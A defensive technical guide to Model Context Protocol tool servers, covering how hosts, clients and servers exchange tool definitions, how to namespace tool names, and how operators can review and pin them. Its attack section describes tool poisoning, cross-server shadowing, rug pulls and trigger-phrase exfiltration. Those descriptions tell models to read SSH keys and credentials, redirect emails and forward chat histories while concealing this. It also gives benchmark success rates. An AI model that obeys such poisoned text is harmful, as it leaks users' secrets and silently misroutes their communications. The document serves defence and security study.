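# Operational controls for connected AI tool servers

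## Tool servers and what an operator can control (from November 2024)

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act, for instance by searching a mailbox or editing a file. Each action the model can request is a tool. Some tools come with the software, and others come from tool servers, which are separate programs running on the same machine or elsewhere. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented MCP as a replacement for the custom connections that developers had been writing for every new data source.

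The people who run a tool server can change what it offers at any time. An operator is the person or organisation that decides which servers an agent may use and under what rules. Operators usually can't prevent these changes, but they can control what reaches the model and what the agent does next. They can tie each tool's name to its server, raise an alert when a tool's published text changes, hold new tools back until someone approves them, keep an inventory of servers, fix each server at a known version, and refuse tools whose names clash with powerful built-in ones. Each control acts at a particular moment in the exchange between agent and server, so this section describes that exchange first.

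### Host, client, server and model

The host is the application that runs the model, connects to tool servers and carries out the model's tool calls. Claude Desktop and Visual Studio Code are both hosts. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, for example, Visual Studio Code creates a second client when it connects to a second server. When the model produces a request to use a tool, the host intercepts it and sends it through the right client, so the model itself never contacts a server.

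The host has most of the responsibility. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host controls which connections exist, enforces security policy and consent, and gathers context from all its clients. Servers should neither read the whole conversation nor "see into" one another. This isolation does not extend to the model, because the host merges the tools of every connected server into a single registry and the model reads the entries together. A sentence in one server's entry can therefore change how the model uses another server's tool, which attackers can exploit.

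The example throughout is an invented agent that works for a small software company. Its built-in tools run shell commands and read and write files. These tools are privileged because whoever can steer them can do nearly anything that the agent's user account can do. The operator has already connected `tracker`, a local server for the company's issue tracker, and `mail`, a remote server run by an email provider. The operator is about to add `notes`, a remote note-taking service that the staff also want. These three names are server IDs assigned by the operator, and they may differ from the names that the servers report for themselves.

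### One tool, from listing to call

To find out what `tracker` offers, its client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of tool definitions. One of them might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_issue",
  "description": "Create an issue in the tracker. Search for duplicates first.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "summary": { "type": "string", "description": "One line" },
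      "details": { "type": "string", "description": "Steps to reproduce" }
    },
    "required": ["summary"]
  }
}
```

In the first specification of the Model Context Protocol, a tool definition had only three parts: a name that identifies the tool, a prose description of what it does, and an input schema that specifies its arguments and their types. The protocol's current tools page lists four more, all optional: a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour, such as that it only reads data.

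Suppose a user types that the login page is broken and asks the agent to report it. The model has the definition in its context and picks `create_issue`. The host looks up which client the tool belongs to, and that client sends a `tools/call` request, shown here without its request number and protocol metadata:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_issue",
    "arguments": { "summary": "Login page returns an error" }
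  }
}
```

The code behind `tracker` runs and returns a result, and the host adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it.

A tool call contains the tool's name and some arguments, but not the description, because the server doesn't need it. The name is therefore the only link between the description and the code, and nothing in the exchange checks that the code's behavior matches the description.

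The description can change the agent's behaviour before anyone calls `create_issue`, even in a conversation where nobody ever calls it. For example, a model that follows the second sentence of the sample, about duplicates, will search the tracker before it files anything. Text inside the schema can have the same effect, since each argument can carry its own description.

None of this is a defect, and guidance on the current tools page depends on it. Under that guidance, if a server deletes shopping baskets after 24 hours, its developer should say so in the description of the tool that creates them, so that the model can consider it when deciding whether to create one. But a malicious instruction reaches the model by the same route and in the same form as a useful one.

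The host determines how much of a tool definition the model receives and when, because MCP covers the exchange of context and leaves its use to the application. A host can put every definition into the model's context at the start or, when many servers are connected, load definitions as they become relevant. Loading on demand delays a description's influence on the model but doesn't remove it.

### Local and remote servers

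`tracker` runs on the company's machine. The operator installed it as a package, and the host starts it as a process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (the "stdio" transport). `mail` runs on the provider's machines, and the client reaches it over HTTP.

The important difference for an operator is whether it holds the server's code. The operator has the files that make up `tracker` and can read them, keep a copy and decline the next release. For `mail`, the operator has only an address, a credential and whatever the server sends back. The provider can replace the program between two calls without anything changing on the company's side. Holding the code brings a different risk, because a local server runs on the company's machine, often with the permissions of the user who started it. It also doesn't give the operator full control, since a local package can fetch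 data, or even its tool descriptions, from a remote service while it runs.

Remote servers are now at least as common as local ones among those that developers publish. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) includes a census of the 24,135 servers listed in the project's public registry on 22 August 2026. Of these, 49.7% were remote only, 43.6% came only as local packages and 5.1% offered both. Thirty-nine days earlier, local packages had led by 50.4% to 42.6%. The study notes that two snapshots don't establish a trend, and a registry counts what people publish rather than what they use. For about half of the listed servers, though, an operator has no package to inspect or pin to a fixed version.

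Published servers also change a good deal. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took a snapshot of the same registry in August 2026 and found that 51.1% of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised between versions. Some 4.2% had moved their remote endpoint to a different hostname while keeping their registry identity, and MCP gives installed clients no sign of such a move. These figures probably understate how much remote servers change, because a provider can alter a remote server's tools without registering a new version.

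### What the first specification left to clients

The November 2024 launch mostly concerned local servers. Claude Desktop could connect to them from the first day, and Anthropic promised toolkits for remote servers "soon". The accompanying specification is revision 2024-11-05 (MCP revisions are named by date), and its rules on tools are on a single page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024).

That page uses capitalised key words with fixed meanings. MUST marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. The safeguards on the client's side are all SHOULDs:

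- There should always be a human who can deny a tool call.
- The application should show which tools the model has, signal when the model uses one, and ask the user to confirm operations.
- The client should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, check results before the model reads them, set timeouts and keep a log.

The specification's overview, in the copy that Glama (2024) keeps, has a stronger-sounding line that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview of the November 2025 revision, keeps the same line, and under that revision key words have their defined force only in capitals. The overview also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

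Almost all of these safeguards apply to the call, so even if a user denied every suspicious call, the model would still have read every tool definition. The one exception is showing the user which tools the model has, which a host could satisfy with a list of names. The first specification didn't recommend that clients show anyone a tool's description before the model reads it, or compare a new definition with the old one when a server's list changes. It also didn't specify whether one confirmation covers a single call or every later call to the same tool, or how to handle two servers that offer tools with the same name.

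The current page has rules on names, but its list of security recommendations for clients is nearly the same as in 2024, with one addition about how clients resolve references inside schemas. Host developers have filled the gap in their own ways. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that use MCP servers and described a field without conventions for configuration, communication or human oversight. Some practices are common, with 85.2% of the applications configuring servers through files and 81.1% using one of the protocol's official software development kits (SDKs). But the configuration file has no common name, so an operator who wants to find out which servers the company's machines already use can't search for a single filename.

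### The protocol in late 2026

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from 28 July 2026, and the maintainers plan the next for 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). The main change in the July revision made MCP stateless. Previously, client and server opened with a handshake and could then share a session. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) records the removal of both, and each request now carries its protocol version and a statement of what the client supports.

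Operators can enforce rules at a gateway, a proxy between agents and tool servers. According to the Model Context Protocol's release post (2026), HTTP requests must now name the method and the tool in their headers, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call to `mail` using the headers alone. To enforce a rule about a call's arguments, it generally still has to read the body.

Anthropic no longer runs MCP by itself. On 9 December 2025 the protocol passed to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body under the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. The new body's top-tier members include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

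The newest adoption figures come from the project's own maintainers. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million SDK downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many people use MCP, though it is clear enough that adoption is growing.

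### Where an operator can step in

An operator who adds `notes` to the agent can intervene at four points: installation, listing, approval and the call. Few operators write their own host, so most intervene through the host's settings or a gateway.

Installation is the decision to connect the server. For a local server, this means running a command on the company's machine, and that command can do harm before the agent sees any tools. SEP-1024, a security proposal in the Model Context Protocol project, covers hosts that set up local servers with one click. It requires the client to show the exact command in full, with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous, and get the user's explicit approval before running anything. `notes` is remote, so there is no command to inspect. Instead, the operator decides whether to trust the address and which credentials to hand over, based on what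 `notes` is that day.

The client requests the tool list repeatedly. Each time it sends `tools/list`, the definitions pass through the host, and through the gateway if there is one, before they reach the model. The host or gateway can rename a tool, compare its definition with a stored copy or omit the tool, but by default it may do none of these. In the Model Context Protocol documentation's sample code, a host that receives notice of a change fetches the new list and updates the model's tools immediately, even in the middle of a conversation.

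Approval means holding back a definition at that point until a person, or a rule that a person wrote, has accepted it. MCP has no message for this step, so the host or the gateway has to supply it. If neither does, the definition goes straight from the server's list to the model. For `notes`, approval is the operator's best chance to read the descriptions, because the model hasn't read them yet.

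The host's last chance to intervene is at the call itself, after the model has chosen a tool and filled in its arguments. The host can show these to the user, ask for confirmation, refuse the call or write a log entry. Some hosts may want to prompt only for risky calls, and annotations can help. A post on annotations by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project suggests that a host might approve a tool automatically if a trusted server marks it as read-only, and ask first if the server marks it as destructive. But the server's developers write these annotations, so clients MUST treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server.

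Even a careful user sees only the arguments sent to `notes`, not what the service does with them. If a description from `notes` leads the model to run a shell command, the request goes to the agent's built-in shell tool and never leaves the host as an MCP message. No gateway for tool servers will catch that call, so only the host can stop it.

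## Attacks through tool definitions (April to August 2025)

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published a series of experiments that attacked agents through tool descriptions, which hosts didn't have to show anyone before the model read them. The main target was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Invariant was developing a security product for agents at the time. It reported demonstrations but no success rates, so its posts show that the attacks could work, but not how reliably.

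### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means placing instructions to the model in a tool definition. In the first experiment of Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), a malicious server offered a tool that added two numbers and took a third argument, a free-text "sidenote". The tool's description began with an accurate line about addition, followed by instructions for the model to first read two files and put their contents in the sidenote. One file was Cursor's list of connected servers, which typically holds credentials for them, and the other was the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other machines. The description also included instructions to cover this up by explaining how addition works.

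The agent read the files and sent their contents to the server in the tool call. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a shortened tool name and hid the arguments. Even the expanded view left out the SSH key.

The failed assumption was that a tool description is only documentation. Confirmation, the specification's main safeguard, did little to protect users who couldn't see what they were confirming. A dialog showing the full arguments would have exposed this attack at the last moment. But Invariant points out that an attacker can also have the model encrypt the data first, so the user would see only meaningless characters.

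### Cross-server shadowing

In the second experiment, Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server that again had a tool for adding numbers. This time the addition tool's description contained instructions for the email tool. All messages had to go to a certain address, supposedly for technical reasons, with the real recipient named in the body. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, the agent addressed the message to the attacker. The change was visible only in the call's arguments, and the agent never mentioned it in the conversation.

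This is cross-server shadowing, in which a definition from one server alters how the model uses another server's tool. It can do harm even if nobody ever calls the malicious tool. Suppose that `notes`, the server our example company is about to add, publishes such a description:

1. The host lists the tools of `tracker`, `mail` and `notes`, and the model reads all the definitions together.
2. A member of staff asks the agent to email a contract to a customer.
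3. The model picks the sending tool from `mail`, but fills in the recipient according to the rule it read in the definition from `notes`.
4. The host passes the call to `mail`, which delivers the message to the address it received.

`notes` plays no part in the last three steps. Its operator-side log is empty, and the log at `mail` contains an ordinary request from an authorised client. Running `notes` in a sandbox, cut off from the company's files, wouldn't stop the attack, because the attack doesn't depend on any code in `notes`. The attack works only if the agent has another tool with enough authority to do damage.

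The failed assumption is that a definition affects only its own tool, and MCP's isolation between servers doesn't make it true.

A malicious description can also stay inactive until something triggers it. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that has the model forward the whole conversation to the attacker once the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you". Someone who tested the server for an afternoon without typing the phrase would probably find nothing wrong.

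### The rug pull

A rug pull is a harmful change to a tool or its definition made after approval. Invariant Labs' first post only described the idea. Six days later, its *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the attack on an agent connected to a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and a malicious one that supplied a fact of the day.

On its first launch, the malicious server published a harmless one-line tool description, which the user approved. On the second launch, the server changed the description to one that redirected outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and added the user's chat history to them. Some hosts at the time showed users a tool's description when they installed a server but, according to Invariant, didn't notify them when it changed.

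Cursor again asked for confirmation before sending a message. The dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and a message that seemed to contain only the word "Hi". A long run of spaces had pushed the rest out of view to the right, and the dialog hid its scrollbar. Cursor then sent the chat history through WhatsApp itself, without calling the malicious server.

What failed this time was the assumption that an approved tool stays the same. The user had approved one text and the model was following another. (Cursor also had a flaw in how it remembered approvals of server configurations, which is a matter for the section on approval.)

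Two days after publication, Invariant added an experiment that used no malicious server. The instructions arrived in a WhatsApp message, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. This is the more familiar form of prompt injection, in which hostile text reaches the model through a tool's results. Invariant had to adapt the injected text to make this work and found it slightly harder than the attack through a tool description. Even a perfect check of every tool definition would not protect an operator from this attack.

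### Why each mechanism needs its own control

The WhatsApp attack used all three mechanisms: it used poisoned text, targeted another server's tool, and delivered the text after approval. Although the attack combined them, a control that stops one mechanism can miss the others.

Defending against tool poisoning requires someone to read the full definition before the model receives it. This review doesn't stop a rug pull, because the definition may be harmless when it is reviewed and change later. To detect a rug pull, the operator needs to compare each new definition with the approved one, usually using fingerprints (hashes of the definitions). This comparison misses a server that was malicious from the start, because its definition never changes.

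Defending against shadowing requires limiting what one server's text can affect. An operator can keep servers it doesn't fully trust away from agents with sensitive tools, or have the host check calls to those tools regardless of what prompted them. Putting a server ID in front of each tool name would not have prevented either demonstration, because both malicious descriptions already referred to their target with a prefix.

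Invariant Labs recommended similar measures: visible descriptions, pinned versions with hashes, and stricter boundaries between servers. It called tool poisoning a critical vulnerability in MCP, but the people who maintain the software have mostly declined to take responsibility for fixing it. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports of related weaknesses with four organisations, which rejected all five (*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026). The reply about MCP's own SDK was that the protection against rug pulls is "host-side review of tool calls". Microsoft replied that the documentation for AutoGen, its agent framework, describes MCP servers as trusted.

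These replies have some merit, since a library that passes messages along can't know which servers its users trust. But reviewing calls works only if the reviewer sees all the arguments and can recognise a wrong one, and Cursor's users in April 2025 couldn't count on either. In practice, the job falls to host developers and operators.

### MCPTox

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), released in August 2025, was the first large test of tool poisoning. It included 1,312 attacks against 45 real MCP servers, which had 353 tools in total. Language models drafted the attacks and people checked them. (The version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 gives the number of attacks as 1,348.) The servers and their ordinary tools were real, but the researchers added the poisoned tools.

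Each case paired a harmless user request with one poisoned tool. The researchers put the poisoned definition into the agent's system prompt next to the server's legitimate tools, made the request, and recorded which tools the model tried to call and with what arguments. The attacks came in three kinds:

- A request for the poisoned tool's apparent function, such as the time, led to a harmful call to another tool.
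- A rule in the poisoned description took effect when the user asked for something else, for example by requiring the model to read an SSH key before any file operation.
- A similar rule left the choice of tool alone and changed an argument, such as the recipient of an email.

The third kind worked best, with an average success rate of 46.7%. This is probably because the model still calls the tool the user wanted, so it has less to detect. The third kind is also the closest to Invariant's email experiment.

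An attack counted as successful only if the model called a separate, legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues consider that outcome highly risky too, so their scores leave out some behaviour an operator would want to prevent. However, the test stopped at the model's proposed call, and a host might have blocked some of those calls before they did harm.

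The paper reports results for 20 agents based on 16 models, four of which ran both with and without reasoning. Attack success rates ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, and averaged about 37%. Explicit refusals were rare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%.

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible because they are better at following instructions. Their clearest evidence is that Qwen3-8b rose from 14.0% to 41.8% with reasoning switched on. The conclusion fit the models of the time but has not held up well as a general rule.

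### Tests on newer models

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the largest 2026 test in July and published it in November. They combined 18 models with 45 attack scenarios in 12 software setups (11 frameworks for building agents, plus OpenAI's API on its own). The tools actually ran, unlike in MCPTox. The agent had access to a file with a planted secret, and a separate web server stood in for the attacker's machine and logged whatever reached it.

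Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, and a second full run differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The differences between models were very large:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 scored runs, citing the poisoned description, which is a big change from the refusal rates in MCPTox. Among Anthropic's models, the newer ones were more resistant, but Mistral Large 3 was less resistant than its predecessor (43.7% compared with 21.6%). An operator therefore can't judge from a model's capability or recency whether it is safe to use with untrusted definitions.

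Recognising an attack doesn't always prevent it. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them it explicitly identified the prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

None of the 12 setups deliberately checked descriptions, and nine of them had overall success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The framework could still matter for an individual model, since Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine setups.

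In about 65% of the successful attacks, the evidence of success was a harmful call that the agent sent, and the attacker's machine logged no contact. The secret reached the attacker's machine in 255 runs, or 2.8% of those scored. The 2.8% figure is a poor estimate of real damage because many of the harmful calls went to dummy tools that couldn't have sent anything out.

Comparing rates between benchmarks is even riskier. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% here. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, and their attacks and scoring certainly differ. R1 may also have made little use of tools in the newer test. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the models completed tasks without an attack, so a model that rarely called tools would look resistant.

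GPT-5.5 shows a similar gap. It scored 12.4% in their test, but 61.8% on attacks through servers and tools in the benchmark by Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*. The 61.8% figure doesn't measure tool poisoning alone, because the category includes hostile tool results and misbehaving server code as well as poisoned definitions, and some of the attacks never pass through anything the model can see.

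Low scores on known attacks may also understate the risk. Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques, which may have been in newer models' training data, and an attacker who knows the target model can keep rewording a description until it works. A rate of 1.5% is a good reason for an operator to prefer one model over another, but not a good reason to let that model read unreviewed definitions.

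These benchmarks are least informative about rug pulls. In MCPTox the poisoned definition is there from the start, so the test can't show whether a host would have detected a change. A better model might refuse to follow the new text, but the host or gateway has to detect that the text is new.

### How often such attacks occur

All of these success rates assume that the user has already connected a malicious server. The frequency of real attacks also depends on how often users connect such servers, which none of the experiments measured.

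Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, puts controlled experiments and confirmed incidents on separate levels of evidence and warns against estimating how common an attack is from evidence that it is feasible. By that standard, Invariant's demonstrations and the benchmarks belong on the experimental level. Malicious servers exist outside the laboratory, but the best-known early case, the postmark-mcp package of September 2025, copied users' emails through its code, without needing a poisoned description.

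## Namespacing tools by server (2025 to July 2026)

A tool call can reach the wrong server even when nobody is attacking the agent. Suppose two servers, `tracker` and `notes`, both offer a tool named `search`. Someone reports that the login page is broken, and the agent follows the description of `create_issue` by searching for duplicates before filing an issue. If the host sends that search to `notes`, the agent finds nothing and files a duplicate. The search text, which might mention a customer or an unreleased product, also goes to an outside provider.

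This is a name collision: two tools available to the same agent under the same name, or under names that the software treats as the same. Collisions happen easily because developers who have never met pick the same short words. The control for them is namespacing, which ties each tool's name to the server that provides it. (Collisions with built-in tools, such as the shell, need a stricter control, which has its own section.)

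### What happens to the second `search`

Without namespacing, a host that receives a second tool named `search` can keep the first, keep the last or raise an error. If it keeps the first, the `search` from `notes` is missing when `tracker` connects first, but a slow start by `tracker` can reverse the result. *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI*, an independent article from April 2026, attributes this behaviour to some agent frameworks but doesn't name them. If the host keeps the last, a newly connected server can receive calls that used to go to a server the company has used for months.

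Raising an error when two servers' tools share a name is safer than silently choosing one, but it stops the agent. hashwnath's pull request *feat(mcp): #1167 add include_server_in_tool_names option to avoid duplicate name collisions* describes this behaviour in the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, and proposes an optional server prefix to prevent it. Any server can halt such an agent, even by accident, by publishing a tool whose name is already in use, and the agent stays halted until the operator resolves the clash.

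A host can't send a model two tools with the same name, because the model providers' APIs reject such requests, according to Microsoft Research's *Tool-space Interference*. Fenner's note *agent: Namespace MCP server tools* records how the code editor Zed fixed this problem by putting the server's name in front of each tool name.

The most detailed account of silent collisions comes from a single user. Imoto, in *I Wired 8 MCP Servers Into One Claude Agent*, had eight servers with 87 tools between them and took six days to notice that three pairs of tools shared a name:

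- Both a web search server and a local file server offered `search`. When Imoto asked for a recent AI safety paper, the agent searched his own notes and reported no result.
- GitHub and Linear, an issue tracker, both offered `create_issue`. An issue meant for GitHub went into a client's Linear project, with a mention of Imoto's private database schema.
- The file server and a cloud storage server both offered `list_files`. A request to list a folder of 12 files brought back about 31,000 tokens of cloud file metadata, and Imoto had to start a new session.

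In each case, the tool from the last server to register had overwritten the earlier one. This is a user report, not a measurement. Imoto says 22% of calls went to the wrong server but doesn't give the number of calls. He cites a protocol revision of 26 March 2026, but the Model Context Protocol changelog lists no revision between November 2025 and July 2026. He attributes the overwriting to both Claude Desktop and Claude Code, although according to other descriptions, Claude Code prefixes every MCP tool. His configuration file is for Claude Desktop, so the report may apply only to that app.

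The failure is plausible, and another user reported a similar one in Cursor. In *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a call to `get_file_contents` meant for the note-taking program Obsidian went to GitHub's server, which required the repository owner. That collision was easy to notice because the two tools needed different arguments, whereas Imoto's misrouted issue caused no error.

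### Prefixes in current hosts

Most of the well-known hosts now add a prefix, though in different formats. For a tool `search` from a server with the ID `notes`, they produce these names:

| Software | Name of the tool | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `mcp__notes__search` | Third-party documentation |
| Codex CLI | `notes/search`, internally | Independent article |
| Cursor | `mcp_notes_search` | Independent article |
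| VS Code | `notes/search` | Third-party guide |
| Gemini CLI | `mcp_notes_search` | Official documentation |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `search`, with an error on duplicates | Pull request |

Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, has the fullest official description of namespacing. It adds a server prefix to every MCP tool, even when names don't collide, and its registry records which server each name belongs to. However, if two servers have the same ID in the configuration and offer a tool with the same name, the later tool overwrites the earlier one.

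ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools that Claude Code users can connect, describes Claude Code's naming pattern in *MCP Tool Name Shortening*. Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal agent, adopted a single format on 15 April 2026. Before that, it used one format for tools loaded at the start and another for tools loaded on demand, so a tool could be reachable when loaded one way but not the other.

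Some software lets the developer choose whether to namespace tools. Agno's *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025) announced an optional tool-name prefix for the Agno agent framework, which a developer has to remember to set when connecting a second server.

Differences in name format can cause trouble for an operator who uses more than one host. easingthemes' *MCP Tool Naming*, the guide behind the VS Code entry, warns that a tool name in the wrong format silently fails to resolve. A rule that forbids a tool could also fail silently because it matches nothing. After writing such a rule, an operator should test it with a harmless call that the host ought to refuse.

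### The protocol's rules on names

The Model Context Protocol had no rules on the format of tool names until November 2025. The rules began as SEP-986, a proposal that the project's own list dates to 16 July 2025. The accepted version allowed names of 1 to 64 characters, using ASCII letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, dots and forward slashes. It allowed slashes partly so that developers could write hierarchical names, such as `user-profile/update`. Names were to be unique "within their namespace", but the proposal didn't define a namespace.

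SEP-986 lists its security implications as "None" and adds that a standard format introduces no new risks. That is fair for the format itself, but two servers can both follow it and still publish tools with the same name, such as `search`.

The text changed before it reached the specification. In the revision of 25 November 2025, the Model Context Protocol tools page raised the maximum length to 128 characters, dropped the slash and replaced "within their namespace" with "within a server". The new wording made the scope of uniqueness clear, but the page still had no advice for a host that connects to several servers.

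In the current revision, 2026-07-28, a note on the Model Context Protocol tools page limits the uniqueness of tool names to a single server and warns that clients and proxies that combine tools from several servers may encounter name collisions. They SHOULD have a way to tell the tools apart, such as prefixing each name with a server identifier. They SHOULD NOT rely on the name a server reports for itself, because two servers may report the same name. The revision's changelog doesn't list the note.

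Using self-reported names in prefixes is also a security risk. In the July revision, servers SHOULD identify themselves in every result through a field called `serverInfo`, but the protocol does not verify it. If a host built its prefixes from that field, `notes` could report its name as `tracker` and publish tools that appear to belong to the issue tracker. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) restricts the field to display, logging and debugging and advises against using it for security decisions. The prefix should therefore come from the operator's server ID. Logs should record that ID too, with the self-reported name at most as an extra field.

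All of this is at the level of SHOULD, and the project's own Python SDK doesn't enforce the format. When a developer registers a tool with a badly formed name, the code in Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation* logs a warning but doesn't block the registration. A host therefore has to check for itself that the names it receives are well formed.

### From exposed name to server

The name that the model sees, after the host or gateway has added any prefix, is the exposed name. The host needs a reliable way back from an exposed name to the server and the tool, and the simplest is a table:

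| Exposed name | Server ID | Tool name |
|---|---|---|
| `tracker__search` | `tracker` | `search` |
| `tracker__create_issue` | `tracker` | `create_issue` |
| `notes__search` | `notes` | `search` |

The host fills the table when it lists the tools and reads it when the model makes a call:

1. The host requests the tool list over its connection to `notes`. It knows the server ID from its own configuration, whatever the server sends back.
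2. For each tool, it joins the server ID and the tool name into an exposed name and looks for that name in the table.
3. If the name is free, the host adds a row. If another tool already has it, the host leaves the new tool out and alerts the operator.
4. The model asks for `notes__search`. The host finds the row and sends a call for plain `search` over the connection to `notes`.

The server never receives the prefix. The HTTP header that names the tool in each request also carries the plain name, as in `Mcp-Name: search` from the sample request in Model Context Protocol's release post. So a gateway that applies rules to this header must also check which server the request is going to, or it will apply the same rules to every server's `search` tool.

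If a gateway presents several servers to the host as one, each tool name gets two server prefixes. The gateway offers `notes__search`, and a host such as Claude Code turns this into `mcp__gateway__notes__search`. A rule for only one of the original servers must be set at the gateway or use the longer prefix, here `mcp__gateway__notes__`.

### Joins that give the same name twice

A prefix doesn't guarantee that exposed names are distinct, because the separator can also occur inside a server ID or a tool name. With a double underscore as the separator, each of these pairs collides:

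| Server ID | Tool name | Exposed name |
|---|---|---|
| `a__b` | `c` | `a__b__c` |
| `a` | `b__c` | `a__b__c` |
| `a_` | `b` | `a___b` |
| `a` | `_b` | `a___b` |

The host can catch these duplicates by checking its table of exposed names. That check doesn't help software that reads the exposed name as plain text, such as a permission rule or a log search. Suppose the operator connects a second notes server under the ID `notes__archive` and lets every tool whose name begins with `notes__archive__` run without confirmation. If `notes` then publishes a tool called `archive__delete`, its exposed name is `notes__archive__delete`, and the rule allows it. The duplicate check doesn't catch this because no two tools have the same name.

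Two conditions on server IDs remove the ambiguity: an ID must not contain a double underscore, and it must not end in an underscore. Then the first double underscore in the exposed name is always the separator. An earlier one would have to lie wholly inside the ID, which the first condition rules out, or consist of the ID's last character and the first character of the separator, which the second condition rules out. Everything before the separator is the server ID and everything after it is the tool name. (For a name in Claude Code's format, the software first removes the fixed `mcp__` at the start.)

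Both conditions apply only to the part the operator chooses. The tool name can contain any number of underscores, so a server can't create the ambiguity through its choice of tool names. Hosts don't necessarily enforce the conditions. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* limits server names to letters, numbers, hyphens and underscores, and that limit alone would permit `notes__archive`.

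If the separator is a single underscore, as in Gemini CLI, the server ID must not contain underscores. Otherwise, a server `team` with a tool `notes_search` and a server `team_notes` with a tool `search` would both become `mcp_team_notes_search`. Firecrawl, a company that sells web search for agents, therefore recommends hyphens in Gemini CLI server names.

The payments company Block adopted a similar rule for its own tools. Block's *Trailmap-scoped tool naming* (2026) explains that its developers wanted a colon separator, as in `gmail:click`, but the names sent to the model could contain only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. They settled on a single underscore and banned underscores and hyphens from the IDs.

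An operator who wants IDs that work with either underscore separator can start each ID with a letter and use only lower-case letters, digits and hyphens. This rule allows `notes-archive` but not `notes__archive`.

### Length, truncation and letter case

MCP allows tool names of up to 128 characters, but the model APIs often allow fewer. In the forum thread *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, a user reported that OpenAI's API had rejected a 66-character name because its limit was 64. Claude has the same limit, and the prefix counts towards it. The fixed parts of Claude Code's format use seven characters, which leaves 57 for the server ID and tool name together.

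A server prefix can push a tool name over the length limit. In a bug report at Drupal, the web publishing system, a tool name of about 50 characters was within the limit, but the prefix `mcp__drupal-local__` added 19 more and the API rejected the result. Shorter server IDs help. ToolUniverse advises its users to change the ID from `tooluniverse` to `tu`, which saves ten characters on every tool name, and it shortens long tool names automatically.

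*MCP fixes and known issues in Claude*, a list by the vendor MintMCP, describes an issue dating from 28 July 2026 in which a single tool name over 64 characters made Claude reject the server's connection and stopped the whole Claude environment from working. If that is right, an update to one server can disable an agent that depends on several others. The host or gateway should check the length of each exposed name before passing it on, and leave out or rename any tool whose name is too long.

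Truncating tool names can make them collide again. Gemini CLI shortens names longer than 63 characters by cutting out the middle, so two long names that begin and end alike can become identical. Zuplo's *Gemini CLI*, a compatibility page last checked on 31 July 2026, identifies this as the failure to watch for. It is most likely with tools generated automatically from a large API, because their names tend to share long stretches of text. A safer method is to shorten the name and add a few characters from a hash of the full server ID and tool name. Different tools will then almost certainly get different names, and the table will still map each name to the right tool.

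Replacing characters can also give two tools the same name. Gemini CLI turns characters that Google's API doesn't accept into underscores, so `item/list` and `item_list` from one server get the same exposed name. OpenAI's API rejects dots, which MCP allows, and a host that replaced them with underscores would give `admin.list` and `admin_list` the same name. The host must therefore check for duplicates after it has made every change to the name.

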